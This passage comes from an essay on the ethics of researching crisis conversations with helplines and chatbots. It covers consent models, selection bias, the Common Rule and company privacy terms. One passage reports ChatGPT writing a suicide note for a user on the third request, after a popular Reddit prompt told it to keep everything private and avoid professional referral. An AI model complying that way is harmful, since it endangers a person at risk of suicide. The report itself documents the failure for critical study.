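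The pilot cost about $900,000 and took more staff time than Crisis Text Line had expected. The organisation replaced it with a few trusted partners and short research residencies. When Pisani and colleagues wrote their paper, none of the 20 teams had published an analysis.

In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024) used archived web pages and public records to trace how Crisis Text Line's data came to be licensed for commercial use. Reierson had volunteered as a counsellor, so his own words are in the data. During the pilot, Crisis Text Line promised researchers on its website that there would be "no commercial use. Never ever ever." The promise had disappeared from the site by 29 July 2017. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was founded that November, and in January 2018 it obtained a licence to use de-identified crisis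 conversations to help build customer service software. Nancy Lublin, the founder of Crisis Text Line, was chief executive of both organisations.

The 2019 paper does not mention Loris.ai, although the company had held its licence for a year when the paper came out. Reierson published an open letter about the paper in November 2021. On 28 January 2022 Politico reported the arrangement with Loris.ai, and a public outcry followed. Crisis Text Line defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, partly by citing the paper as evidence that its practices had produced principles for ethical data sharing. Within three days of the Politico story, it announced the end of the data sharing in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, while still describing the relationship as "open and public". It also asked Loris.ai to delete the data it had received.

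Dena Trujillo, who became Crisis Text Line's chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that Loris.ai had no access to the data after early 2020 and that the organisation gained nothing financially from sharing it.

The technology scholar danah boyd was a founding board member of Crisis Text Line and had overseen its research programme. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), she wrote that people in crisis "were not consenting to be studied". The terms of service (ToS) contractually permitted research, but she knew that nobody would read them and had advised her colleagues to assume the same. "A ToS is not consent," she wrote. She had supported the research anyway because she thought it would help later texters. She had also voted to create Loris.ai, which she said she would not do again.

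### Which criticisms concern research and which concern commerce

Some of Reierson's criticisms do not depend on Loris.ai. He argues that a link to terms of service is not research consent, that volunteers as well as texters were research subjects, and that the paper barely dealt with children. He also objects that several authors had not declared their ties to Crisis Text Line. The journal's *Correction* (2024) added the missing affiliations, which included those of one staff member, two members of the clinical advisory board and seven members of the data ethics committee. These ties matter because the people vouching for the consent process had helped to design it or advised the organisation that used it.

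He also criticizes Crisis Text Line for dropping a promise never to allow commercial use and then licensing the conversations for a purpose unrelated to helping people in crisis, in a deal where one person ran both sides.

Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Authors' Reply*, answered only the criticisms of the research. They agreed that the terms could have been simpler but stood by their guidelines, and pointed out that Loris.ai began after the pilot had ended. Their main defence on consent was that every project went to an IRB, which would examine the consent process and the protection of vulnerable people. But they also noted that IRBs often classify the analysis of de-identified data as not human-subjects research. If a board does that, it may never examine consent, leaving the unread link as the only thing resembling consent.

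In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, the journal's editor, Gunther Eysenbach (2025), took a middle position. He accepted that offering a link does not necessarily amount to informed consent, but thought the Loris.ai affair was a separate matter that did not undermine the research guidelines. He also set out the argument that people who use free services implicitly agree to data mining. That argument is weak for crisis conversations, because someone may expect a company to use their data to sell advertising without agreeing to let a stranger read about their plan to die.

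The American privacy group EPIC had supported Crisis Text Line's work on giving academics aggregate or scrubbed data, but it said that commercial research on crisis messages was wrong however carefully anyone scrubbed them (EPIC, 2022). Contextual integrity helps to explain this view. A study of how counsellors can help suicidal texters stays close to the reason people texted, whereas customer service software has no connection with it. According to *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025), a blog post on the exchange, Reierson thinks the authors' distinction between commercial and non-commercial use plays down the importance of speaking out against the commercial sharing.

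The distinction is also harder to apply to chatbots, because the company is commercial from the start. When the psychologist marks two replies as poor, she may protect the next suicidal user and also improve a product that her employer sells. Asking whether a study is meant to help people in crisis would be more useful than asking whether anyone makes money.

WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether you would keep texting the helpline if it replied that it would use the conversation to help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. If many people would stop when told this plainly, the organisation can't claim that they agreed to it because it was in the small print. This is a reason to explain research to people when they are well, rather than when they are in danger and might stop texting, and to drop the uses that nobody would want to explain.

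### Shout

Shout, a British helpline run by the charity Mental Health Innovations, had a similar but smaller controversy. *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021) analysed 271,445 of its conversations, containing about 10.8 million messages. The study had ethical approval, the charity removed names and contact details first, and the researchers could read the text only on a secure server. But a bot sent texters the terms in the same automatic reply that asked them what was wrong, which was a very bad time to present them.

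The New Daily's *Royals' mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022) reported that the charity had given outside researchers entire conversations, some with people as young as 13. The report was about academic research, so removing the commercial motive would not have satisfied these critics.

Only about 14% of texters in the study filled in an optional survey afterwards, so Liu and colleagues trained a model on the survey answers to infer from a conversation whether the texter was 13 or under, autistic or non-binary. They had good reasons, such as protecting children and offering more suitable support. But this raises a sharper question about consent, because the model was built to estimate answers that people who skipped the survey had chosen not to give.

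For a later report on 2.5 million conversations, Shout also consulted nine people who had used the service. Nine people can't consent for everyone else, but they can tell researchers which uses would feel like a betrayal. Researchers can't learn that from a contract or from a word list used to remove names.

### Other ways of asking

Companies could ask for consent in several other ways. Each makes different demands on the user and leaves out different people.

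| Arrangement | What it demands of the user | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in at sign-up | A decision about conversations not yet written | People who distrust the company or skip the question |
| Request after the crisis | Going back to a painful night and deciding about a particular text | People who died, are still unwell or have left the service |
| Broad consent | Accepting a range of future studies without knowing the details | People who would accept some of the studies but not others |
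| Renewable consent | Deciding again when the research or the person's situation changes | People who stop answering, some of them because they are ill |
| Donation with withdrawal | Finding the log, handing it over and knowing how to take it back | People without the time, energy or skill, and those who see nothing wrong with the chat |

An opt-in at sign-up is especially useful because most people will be well when they see it. For the consent to be meaningful, the opt-in has to be a separate question with no box ticked in advance, and the service has to work just as well for those who say no. The question could also say directly that a researcher may read conversations about suicide. Users still have to imagine a crisis that may never come, which people are not especially good at doing.

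Asking for consent after the crisis solves this problem, because the man would know exactly what he had written. But the request might upset him, and it would reveal that the company had flagged him. A relative who picked up his phone might learn this too. The company would also have to decide when to ask without knowing whether he was still in danger.

Broad consent suits research that nobody has designed yet, and a large archive would be hard to run without it. But the wider the range of studies it covers, the less people know about what they are accepting. Renewable consent corrects that, but it requires repeated messages, which many people will ignore. A company then has to decide whether to treat silence as consent. For crisis conversations, it should treat silence as refusal, since the person who does not reply may be in hospital.

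Donation requires the most effort and gives the strongest evidence that someone wanted to take part. Donors still may not understand everything they are sharing, because few will reread hundreds of conversations before uploading them. The right to withdraw also needs to be easy to find. Crisis Text Line texters could have their data deleted by using a codeword, which boyd recalls counsellors learned to share with those who asked. Texters who didn't know they could delete their data would not have asked. According to Trujillo, they can now send the word DELETE, although deleting data can't undo findings that researchers have already published.

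Combining the first two arrangements would probably work best. The company would ask users for consent while they are well, then give them some weeks after a crisis to withdraw it before any researcher opens the conversation. Users could then decide once while they are competent and again when they know what is at stake. This would not help with research that has to be quick, and it would still miss many of the people who matter most.

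### Who is missing when researchers ask

Users who have died cannot answer a request for consent. People who are still psychotic may see no reason to study a chatbot they believe in, and people harmed by a chatbot may refuse to give its maker anything more. If these people received worse replies than other users, a study limited to those who consent will make the chatbot's replies look better than they were.

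Suppose 1,000 users have a crisis conversation with a chatbot, and it answers 100 of them dangerously. Researchers ask all 1,000 for consent to study their conversations. Of the 100 who received a dangerous answer, only five agree, compared with 180 of the other 900. The researchers would then find dangerous answers in five of 185 conversations, a rate of 2.7%, when the true rate is 10%. A larger sample would make them more confident in the wrong figure without correcting this selection bias.

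The error can also be an overestimate, as it probably was in the Stanford-led study, which recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. If 40 of the 100 people in the example took part because they were angry, the apparent rate would be about 18%.

Researchers can try to correct such errors by comparing people who agreed with people who did not. But this requires information about those who refused. The Shout researchers sought roughly this kind of information when they inferred facts about texters who had skipped the survey. A company could limit the intrusion by comparing only numbers, such as how long conversations were or how often a classifier flagged them. It should say in advance that it will do so.

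Studying conversations without consent does not remove selection bias. The Shout researchers had every conversation but excluded 85,803 of them, nearly a third, because they were unusually short or long. The very long ones typically came from texters at very high risk. The argument that research without consent captures the gravest cases therefore holds only if researchers keep those cases in the analysis.

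### What people say they would accept

Alzughbi and colleagues asked 157 people whether they would take part in different designs of an imaginary study. The designs varied in seven features, including the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would ask again before reusing it. Each participant judged 12 of the 864 possible designs, and on average they were willing to take part in 61.4% of those they judged.

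Anonymity mattered most by far. People were least willing to take part when the researchers would link the conversation to their name and email address, more willing with partial anonymity, and most willing when told that nobody could trace it back to them. They were also less willing to talk about medical advice than about films, although some chose the medical studies because they thought them important.

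Participants were less willing when the researchers would never contact them again about new uses of their data, but a simple notice worked about as well as a chance to opt out or a request to opt in. The differences in willingness were significant only when the researchers planned to keep the data indefinitely, and the form of consent made little difference when the data was fully anonymous.

The study gives limited support for the idea that companies need only remove names and send a notice. Its participants had joined a website that pays people to take part in research, so people who dislike research were probably missing. They judged imaginary studies that they could refuse in advance, and none involved reusing a conversation that someone had written while suicidal. The most popular condition was a promise of complete anonymity, which is very hard to keep for a long and personal conversation.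 People who would agree because of that promise have not agreed to the weaker protection that researchers can actually offer.

The evidence on companies is mixed. Alzughbi and colleagues found that people were on average as willing to use a model run by OpenAI as one run by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, but preferred the agency when the topic was medical and the data would not be used for training. Eysenbach cites a study in 12 European countries in which people trusted technology and drug companies with health data less than they trusted pure research. The two studies asked about different things, and people may care less about who runs the model than about who profits from the data.

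The views of people who have been through a crisis would help most. They could say whether they would want to be asked for consent at all, how long after the crisis the request should come, and whether they would mind a clinician reading the conversation more than a program summarising it. A company that already contacts users about new features could ask some of these people, starting with those who have volunteered to talk about their experience.

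### Minors

According to NPR, a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that as many as one in five teenagers and young adults use digital tools such as chatbots for their mental health. Research on children normally requires a parent's permission and the child's agreement, though ethics boards can waive the parent's permission under certain conditions. Reierson complained that the 2019 paper said almost nothing about this, and the authors replied that institutional review boards were responsible for protecting minors.

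Asking parents for permission can harm the child it is meant to protect. A 14-year-old may have turned to a chatbot because she could not tell her parents that she was cutting herself, or because one of them was hurting her. A letter asking for their permission would reveal the secret. But relying on her agreement alone leaves a heavy decision to a child who may be desperate to please whoever is asking.

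Excluding every suspected minor would avoid some of these problems, but researchers would learn very little about how chatbots respond to suicidal children. A better compromise would be to seek the young person's agreement and have someone who knows about child protection and is independent of the company decide whether it is safe to involve a parent.

### People mentioned in the conversation

The man can agree to share his own story, but not on behalf of his sister, whose drinking is part of it. She has no account, no settings to change and no codeword to send. If researchers asked her permission, they would reveal to her that her brother had planned to die after her wedding.

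Consent is therefore usually the wrong way to protect people like her. People have always talked about their families to friends and doctors, and giving every relative a veto would make almost all crisis conversations impossible to study. Researchers owe her other protections, such as removing or changing details about her, refusing to analyse her behaviour, and not quoting passages she would recognise. They can also ask people who donate their logs to mark anything about someone else that should not be shared further.

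The volunteers at Crisis Text Line were in a different position, because the organisation knew who they were and could have asked for their consent. Trujillo says they had all accepted a policy that disclosed research use. Reierson wrote to the legal department in 2022 to ask whether volunteers had consented to research and got no answer. A few months later, he found new volunteer terms on the website, which applied only from then on.

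### The dead and their relatives

Sophie Rottenberg's family learned a lot from her ChatGPT log after she died, but no one can know much about what she would have wanted. Her mother, Laura Reiley, first searched Sophie's text messages, search history and journals for an explanation. Months later, Sophie's best friend asked to see her laptop and found the conversations. Reiley, a journalist, shared nearly 1,800 pages of them with NPR, which showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit.

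Whiteside thought the chatbot had answered Sophie's requests without attending to her state of mind. It missed her shame and did not explore why she was unwilling to tell her therapist. In the log, ChatGPT also refuses twice to write a suicide note and complies the third time. A developer could test for and correct these specific failures, and a survey of living users would not have produced this record of them.

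According to WKBW, a Buffalo television station, Sophie had given the chatbot a prompt telling it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. That is some evidence that she would have objected, but it isn't very strong. NPR reports that she used a popular prompt from Reddit, so the words about privacy may not have been her own. Even if they were, she may have been trying to stop people from intervening while she was alive. She might have been horrified by the use of her conversations after her death, or she might have accepted it if it helped others.

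Relatives have a real claim to such a log, since they are trying to understand a death and may be mentioned in the text. They also have their own interests, and some are suing the chatbot's maker, though Sophie's parents chose not to. A spouse and a parent may disagree, and the person with the password may be the one the dead person complained about most. Families who blame the chatbot are probably more likely to come forward, so selection bias affects these logs as well.

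A family's permission is therefore better than none, but it is not the dead person's consent. Researchers should look for anything the person said about sharing, ask whether other close relatives object, and publish only as much of the text as they need to support the finding. Companies could prevent some of the uncertainty by letting users decide in advance what happens to their conversations and who may speak for them.

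### The harm that requiring consent can do

The best case against a strict consent rule comes from boyd. Crisis Text Line used past conversations to train new counsellors and to decide which texters to answer first when there were too few volunteers. She argued that this was ethical without explicit consent and that not doing it would have been unethical. If the organisation had used only the conversations of people who agreed, it might have trained its program for finding the most urgent texts on an unrepresentative group, and someone in the middle of a suicide attempt might have waited longer.

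The same could happen with chatbots. If suicidal people who write in euphemisms rarely consent, a classifier trained on consenting users' conversations may keep missing them. Future users have no say in this, and some may die because of a rule meant to protect people like them. This is a serious objection to treating consent as an absolute requirement, and collecting 19 donated logs does not resolve it.

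The concern that refusals will distort the results is less convincing as a reason not to ask at all. Companies can often ask some users, measure the distortion, and seek an ethics board's permission to proceed without consent only where it matters. They can tell people plainly what they are doing even when they do not need consent. The research also has to produce a real benefit. Crisis Text Line could point to better training and faster replies, whereas the 20 academic projects had yet to publish anything when Pisani and colleagues described them.

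The argument also needs to limit the purposes for which the data can be used, because almost any use can benefit future users if the chain of reasoning is long enough. By her own account, boyd voted for Loris.ai because she hoped it would teach more people to handle a crisis, so that fewer would need a helpline. Reierson also warns that waiving consent can make people lose trust in the system of care that serves them, and those who stay away for that reason will not appear in its data.

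## What research ethics boards require and where their authority stops

An ethics board can let researchers read crisis conversations without asking the people who wrote them, but many such studies never go before a board. In the United States, most of the boards' authority comes from the Common Rule. Its current wording, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), took effect in July 2018, and a further rule in October 2024 made no substantive amendments (Federal Register, 2024). The Common Rule amounts to a series of questions about a study, and a study of crisis conversations can fall outside review at nearly every one.

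### Who has to follow the rule

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a study that a chatbot company pays for and runs on its own users, however sensitive the conversations are. If the psychologist who read the man's log studied 10,000 such logs and published the results, the Common Rule would not require her employer to submit the plan to an ethics board.

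States can go further, because the federal rule leaves their laws in place. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it. Many universities also review all their research on people, whether or not it is federally funded. A company may seek board review voluntarily, and has some reason to if it wants to publish, since many journals ask for an ethics statement.

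### Research or product improvement

Under the rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include testing and evaluation. The word "designed" makes the initial purpose important. The psychologist's scoring was meant to fix one chatbot, so it probably isn't research. If her employer decides six months later that the scores would interest other companies, it can present the resulting paper as a by-product of routine quality work, although the man's position is the same whether or not the work counts as research. But a company that plans from the start to publish has designed research, even if it also expects to improve its product.

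Journalism about particular people does not count as research, so NPR didn't need a board's permission to show Sophie Rottenberg's log to a psychologist. The rule also excludes public health surveillance that a public health authority orders or authorises, and lists tracking injuries from consumer products as an example. A health department that ordered chatbot companies to report suicides linked to their products could therefore collect some crisis conversations without IRB review, but a company can't authorise such surveillance itself.

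### Living people whom the researcher could identify

The next question is whether the research has a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom the researcher obtains certain information. People can become human subjects when researchers interact with them or change their surroundings for research purposes. If researchers gave half of a chatbot's suicidal users a new style of reply and compared the two groups' outcomes, those users would be human subjects even if the researchers never learned their names. If the aim was to measure the effect on the users' mental health, the study would also be a clinical trial.

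Research that gets its information by interacting with people involves human subjects even after the researcher replaces names with code numbers, according to guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2018). A team that surveys people about harm from a chatbot and asks for their logs, as the Stanford-led team did, therefore cannot avoid review by coding the answers this way.

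Researchers who only read stored text are still studying human subjects if they use identifiable private information. Private information includes anything a person supplied for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record. A personal conversation with a chatbot fits that description well. The conversation is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator".

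Whether the man counts as a human subject can therefore depend on who has the file. The company can look up his account, but a university researcher who receives the same text without the account details may have no ready way to identify him. He might then no longer count as a human subject, even though the text still includes the details about the wedding and the final warning. Text without names can sometimes be traced to a person, and a researcher who calls her data de-identified may never have tested whether her data can be traced. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, consulting experts in re-identification.

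The definition depends on whom the information is about, so the sister could also be a human subject, even though she never typed anything. A researcher who can identify her has learned about her drinking.

The Common Rule does not count the dead as human subjects. The psychologist does not know whether the man killed himself after the wedding. If he did, the rule would not protect him when researchers studied his identifiable log. The people whom a chatbot failed most badly may therefore have the least protection. A board might still have authority over the log because it identifies his sister, who is alive, but this would protect his privacy only indirectly.

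### Exempt secondary research

One exemption from most of the rule covers research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. It applies regardless of how the text became public or whether the writer knew, so it can cover WildChat and perhaps a shared link that a researcher finds through a search engine.

Another exemption applies when researchers record the information in a way that does not readily identify anyone, do not contact the people and do not re-identify them. Because the first condition concerns only what researchers write down, one could open a log with the user's name at the top, note only that a suicidal user received two poor replies, and still qualify. She would lose the exemption if she found a recent suicide plan and contacted the user, so it is a bad fit for research on people who may be in danger. Two further exemptions cover health information that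 federal privacy rules already regulate and some data collected by the government.

These exemptions also apply to children's conversations, but the exemption for interviews and surveys does not cover children. A researcher might not need a board's approval to read a 14-year-old's conversations with a chatbot, but would need it to interview her about them.

### When a board can waive consent

Suppose a university team with federal funding wants to follow 5,000 suicidal users of a chatbot for a year to see whether its replies get worse. The team needs account data to link each person's conversations, so no exemption applies. It must get either informed consent or a waiver of consent, for which HHS lists five conditions.

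First, the research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likelihood and size of the expected harm are no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Reading a stored chat does not by itself injure the writer, but if the file leaked, people could lose jobs or custody of their children, and one leak could expose all 5,000. Reasonable boards could disagree about whether a small chance of such serious harm is minimal. They would find the risk easier to accept if the team never saw names and worked on a server that blocked copying.

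Second, the team must show that the research "could not practicably be carried out" without the waiver. An anonymous helpline cannot ask its past callers for consent, but a chatbot company can message all its users, so its team would have to show that asking would bias the results. Sometimes it would. In the earlier invented example, studying only people who agreed cut the apparent rate of dangerous answers from 10% to 2.7%.

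To qualify for the waiver, the team must also need the information in identifiable form, and the waiver must not harm users' rights or welfare. The researchers must give people more information afterwards when appropriate. A general notice to all users would avoid revealing whom the company had flagged.

A board also cannot waive consent for research on someone's identifiable information if that person has refused broad consent to it. This could discourage companies from asking for broad consent, because a board can still grant a waiver for users who were never asked. The restriction covers only identifiable information, so researchers can get around a refusal by removing the names.

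Even if a board grants a waiver, it can approve the study only if it finds that the team has minimised the risks and that they are reasonable in relation to the benefits, including the knowledge gained. Under the rule, however, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. If the study led to a classifier that companies later used to report suicidal users to the police, the board would not be expected to weigh that harm. This omission is serious because future users may care more about such a classifier than about who read the original conversations.

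### Children and adults with impaired judgement

A study must include additional safeguards when some subjects, such as children or people with impaired decision-making capacity, are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The rule leaves the choice of safeguards to the board. A board that regularly reviews such research must consider adding a member who has experience with these subjects. For crisis conversations, that could be a clinician who treats suicidal patients or someone who has been through a crisis.

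A separate part of the HHS regulations covers research with children. It lets a board waive the usual requirement for a parent's permission if that requirement would not reasonably protect the child, as with abused or neglected children, and another safeguard is in place.

There is no equivalent part for adults with impaired judgement. A legally authorised representative can consent for someone who is unable to, but the man has no representative and may be able to decide for himself by Thursday, so it would be better to wait and ask him.

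When researchers ask for consent, they must give people enough opportunity to consider the decision and must minimise undue influence. The consent may not release the researchers or their institution from liability for negligence. A link to terms of service that appears while someone is typing about wanting to die would probably not meet the first requirement, and many companies' terms would break the rule on liability.

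All these safeguards apply only to studies under review. If a researcher's data count as de-identified, the rule requires no extra protection for a psychotic user or a child.

### When a university researcher joins

A university co-author does not automatically bring a company's whole project before an ethics board. That depends on who funds the work, the university's policy, and what the academic does. If she handles identifiable logs in a federally funded study, her university's board has to consider it. If she sees only counts and summaries, as the outside researchers did in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, her work may not count as human subjects research.

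Having an academic co-author does not necessarily bring a company's experiment under a university ethics board's review. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds to see whether their own posts would change, and it published the results in 2014 with academic co-authors. Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher had seen only the results. If Cornell had altered the feeds itself, that would clearly have counted as an intervention.

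New York University's medical school IRB approved the procedures for *DIAL*, a study of a mental health chatbot. Six of the study's eight authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot. Another was a psychiatry researcher at the university, who had funding from both Slingshot and the US National Institute of Mental Health. Companies can rely on a university's board in this way under a written agreement. When a federally supported project involves several US institutions, one board usually reviews all the American work.

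If the company collects and de-identifies the conversations before an academic joins the project, her ethics board may see only a request to analyse an existing file. An academic who wants a meaningful review should insist on it before the company chooses whose conversations to collect.

### How researchers handled seven studies

Studies combine consent and review in very different ways. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released the conversations of ten people who had talked to an AI companion for up to 120 days. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health from a paid panel.

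Three other studies used conversations between people in crisis and human counsellors. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025) measured whether users' language became less distressed during a chat. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (Ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues, 2026) looked for unrealistically negative patterns of thought in 71,148 chats with the Dutch helpline 113. *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* (Castillo, Clarkin and colleagues, 2025) described a Canadian project on how police officers, firefighters and similar workers use crisis lines.

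| Study | What people had agreed to or been told | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Between Help and Harm* | Whatever the providers of 12 public datasets had arranged | Nobody; its authors judged review unnecessary |
| *DIAL* | Opt-in to research when they joined | NYU medical school's IRB |
| Behnam and colleagues | Consent to research and public release | The operator's own committee |
| Wang and colleagues | Paid opt-in through a data company | The ethics section names no board |
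| Mazzer and colleagues | A general notice about research | University of Canberra's ethics committee |
| Ten Thij and colleagues | Terms that applied to anyone using the chat | Indiana University's IRB |
| Castillo and colleagues | Linked terms for texters; a recorded message for callers | A Toronto hospital's ethics board |

Using public datasets spares researchers from collecting new private conversations and lets others check their work. *Between Help and Harm* used such datasets and took sensible precautions, including making no attempt to identify anyone. But nobody outside the team had to ask how each dataset's provider had obtained the messages or how well it had removed identifying details. The paper's ethics statement cites "typical institutional policies" on public, de-identified data. The team worked in Spain, the Czech Republic and Britain, where the US Common Rule's exemptions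 do not settle whether a study needs review.

*DIAL* has the best combination of consent and review, because users could decide separately about research and a university board examined the procedures. People who join a mental health service may also be less surprised by mental health research than people who use ChatGPT for job applications. The consent still has the weaknesses of any opt-in at sign-up.

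Panel members know they are selling access to their conversations, and Wang and colleagues restricted who could see the data. But the wider collection had more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users, an average of over 400 each, so people may well have forgotten some of what they handed over. If OpenAI's rate applied to them, about four of those users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Researchers studying money and health questions can therefore end up holding crisis conversations they didn't set out to collect.

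Independent boards reviewed the three crisis-line studies, but the studies relied on notices that people in distress could easily miss. Lifeline Australia's users were anonymous, so Mazzer and colleagues could not ask for individual consent. They kept the data in a secure environment that Lifeline controlled, and they used software to count words in 6,618 chats. Even so, Lifeline staff read 200 of the transcripts, and a researcher then read another 100 to refine the word lists.

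The Dutch helpline kept the raw data, and ten Thij and colleagues reported only combined results. An American board gave the study specific approval, although the users were writing to a Dutch service. Treating use of the chat as agreement makes it very hard to refuse, because someone who objects to research has to give up the chat.

The Canadian case is the most troubling on consent. A recording told callers that their calls might be monitored or recorded for quality control and that they could visit a website for more information. It did not tell them that researchers might read transcripts. The website's terms allowed research on de-identified data if the research had ethics approval, reported combined results and helped to improve crisis lines. The hospital's legal and privacy offices and its ethics board decided that these terms made further consent unnecessary.

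Castillo and colleagues did use other protections. Crisis-line staff removed names, places and unusual details before sharing the 118 eligible conversations, and seven co-researchers, most of them from the professions under study, helped guide the project. These protections matter because fear that colleagues will find out is one reason such workers don't seek help. The project excluded anyone under 18, which avoided the problem of parental permission.

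### Ethics review inside companies

The ten people in the companion study gave the clearest consent of any group in the table, but their study had one of the weakest ethics reviews. Behnam and colleagues disclose that the ethics committee of the operator, Quis Lab, was not independent and that no IRB took part. Four of the five authors worked for Quis Lab, two of them as executives.

The release also revealed an unusual amount about the people in it. It includes 27,218 messages, with a profile of each person and an account of how they think, feel and make decisions. A model rewrote every message and replaced names with invented ones, and the terms of release forbid users to identify anyone. The authors acknowledge that removing identifiers does not remove authorship. An independent reviewer might have asked whether outsiders needed the full record of each relationship, or whether approved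 researchers could have used the records on a secure server.

An internal committee may lack safeguards that the Common Rule requires of an IRB. An IRB must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review, except to provide information. The board can suspend a study, and the institution's officials cannot approve research the board has not approved.

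A company committee could meet all these standards voluntarily. The last would probably be the hardest, because executives would have to accept that the committee could stop a study they wanted. A company that won't accept that could hire an outside board, at least for studies in which people read crisis conversations. Internal reviewers would still be useful, because they know what the company stores and who can see it.

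### A legal finding and an ethical judgement

Calling a study "not human subjects research" means only that a particular regulation doesn't apply to it, though researchers often report this as if it settled whether the study was ethical. Reading the man's conversation with his account number attached may require approval, while reading it without the number may not, but he might mind a stranger reading about his sister just as much either way. Without review, nobody independent has to ask whether the study is worth doing or what the reader will do if they find a plan.

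The rule stops where it does because people are much less likely to be harmed if nobody can identify them, and because boards have limited time. One stated aim of the 2017 revision was to reduce delays for researchers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to one in 1,000 suicidal users, and 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI's estimate implies for ChatGPT. If approving a study that would reveal the flaw takes six weeks, about 7,200 people could receive dangerous answers in the meantime.

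This is a good argument against requiring full board review for every word count. It is less convincing for a company that already knows about the flaw, because the company can correct its product without anyone's permission. The delay mostly hurts outside researchers, who may find problems that the company has missed or would rather not publish.

The Common Rule also has a quicker procedure, in which one experienced reviewer can approve certain kinds of minimal-risk research, though only the full board can reject a study. A similar procedure would suit studies in which people read de-identified crisis conversations in full, provided the reviewer knows about suicide or psychosis. Studies that only use software to count words could have a lighter check.

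### Canada's alternative

Canada's national policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (TCPS 2), comes closer to this arrangement because it separates review from consent. Researchers generally need an ethics board's review to reuse information from which names have been removed, but they do not need consent if the information is no longer identifiable. The Canadian crisis-line project fits this pattern, since a board reviewed it and let it proceed without the callers' consent.

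TCPS 2 is also stricter about public text. Finding a conversation online does not exempt it from review if the person could still reasonably expect privacy, so a researcher with a collection of shared chat links would have more to explain than under the American exemption. To use identifiable information without consent, researchers must respect any preferences that people are known to have expressed about its use, so a chatbot user's decision to opt out would count even if it was not a formal refusal of research.

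Canadian boards still allowed researchers to use a recording about quality control instead of an explanation of the research, so requiring review does not guarantee that the review is demanding. TCPS 2 binds institutions that receive money from Canada's federal research agencies, and it exempts quality improvement that an organisation does only for its own purposes. It would not apply to a Toronto chatbot company that pays its own psychologist to read crisis conversations, just as the Common Rule does not apply to the man's chatbot company.

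## What terms of service and health-data law allow

Where no ethics board has authority, a company's terms and the laws where its users live determine who may read a crisis conversation. The terms permit many uses. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, lets the company use what people type to conduct research, develop its services and prevent harm to users or anyone else. These permissions are the same for a message describing a suicide plan as for a routine one.

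### Who may read a conversation

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated on 4 May, allows staff to review what the company's software flags. A help article that OpenAI updated in early December 2026 lists four reasons an employee or contractor may open a chat: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model's performance. OpenAI logs every access.

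The psychologist's grading of the man's chat would count as improving the model. A study of how suicidal people write about their families would not clearly fit anything on the list, even though the privacy policy allows research in general terms. OpenAI may count such work as model improvement, or do it only on de-identified text, but users have no way to tell. The article also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which is reasonable advice about a passport number but little help to someone who has nobody else to tell.

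Anthropic restricts who may read users' chats more tightly than it restricts other uses of them. In an undated help article, Anthropic says its employees cannot open conversations by default. It makes exceptions for chats that users share as feedback and for enforcement of its usage policy, where only designated members of its trust and safety team may review chats.

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, captured the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. That version newly permits Anthropic to use data for research on the effects of AI on society and to protect the safety of the user or anyone else. It also lets Anthropic publish aggregated, de-identified or anonymised findings. A later version is dated 10 September 2026, and the main change ConductAtlas found in it concerned users in Korea.

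A researcher at Anthropic could therefore run Clio on the man's conversation but, going by the help article, could not simply open it. A trust and safety reviewer could open it if the software had flagged it as a possible breach of the rules. A suicidal message is an odd fit for that category, because a man who writes that he wants to die has not misused the service. A company that handles his chat this way gets permission to read it by treating him as a suspected rule-breaker.

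Google was more explicit about human review in the privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot in force in late 2025. It told users that trained reviewers, including some who worked for contractors, read a sample of chats after Google had disconnected the chats from users' accounts. It asked users not to type anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

These terms suit hired clinicians better than independent academics. Anthropic's policy on people who do not use its products allows disclosure to partners for research and auditing, but the partners must follow Anthropic's instructions. An academic who chooses her own question and publishes unwelcome findings does not meet that condition. OpenAI can share de-identified or aggregated data with third parties, so she is more likely to receive text without identifying details, or summary figures, than a full log.

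### Opting out of training

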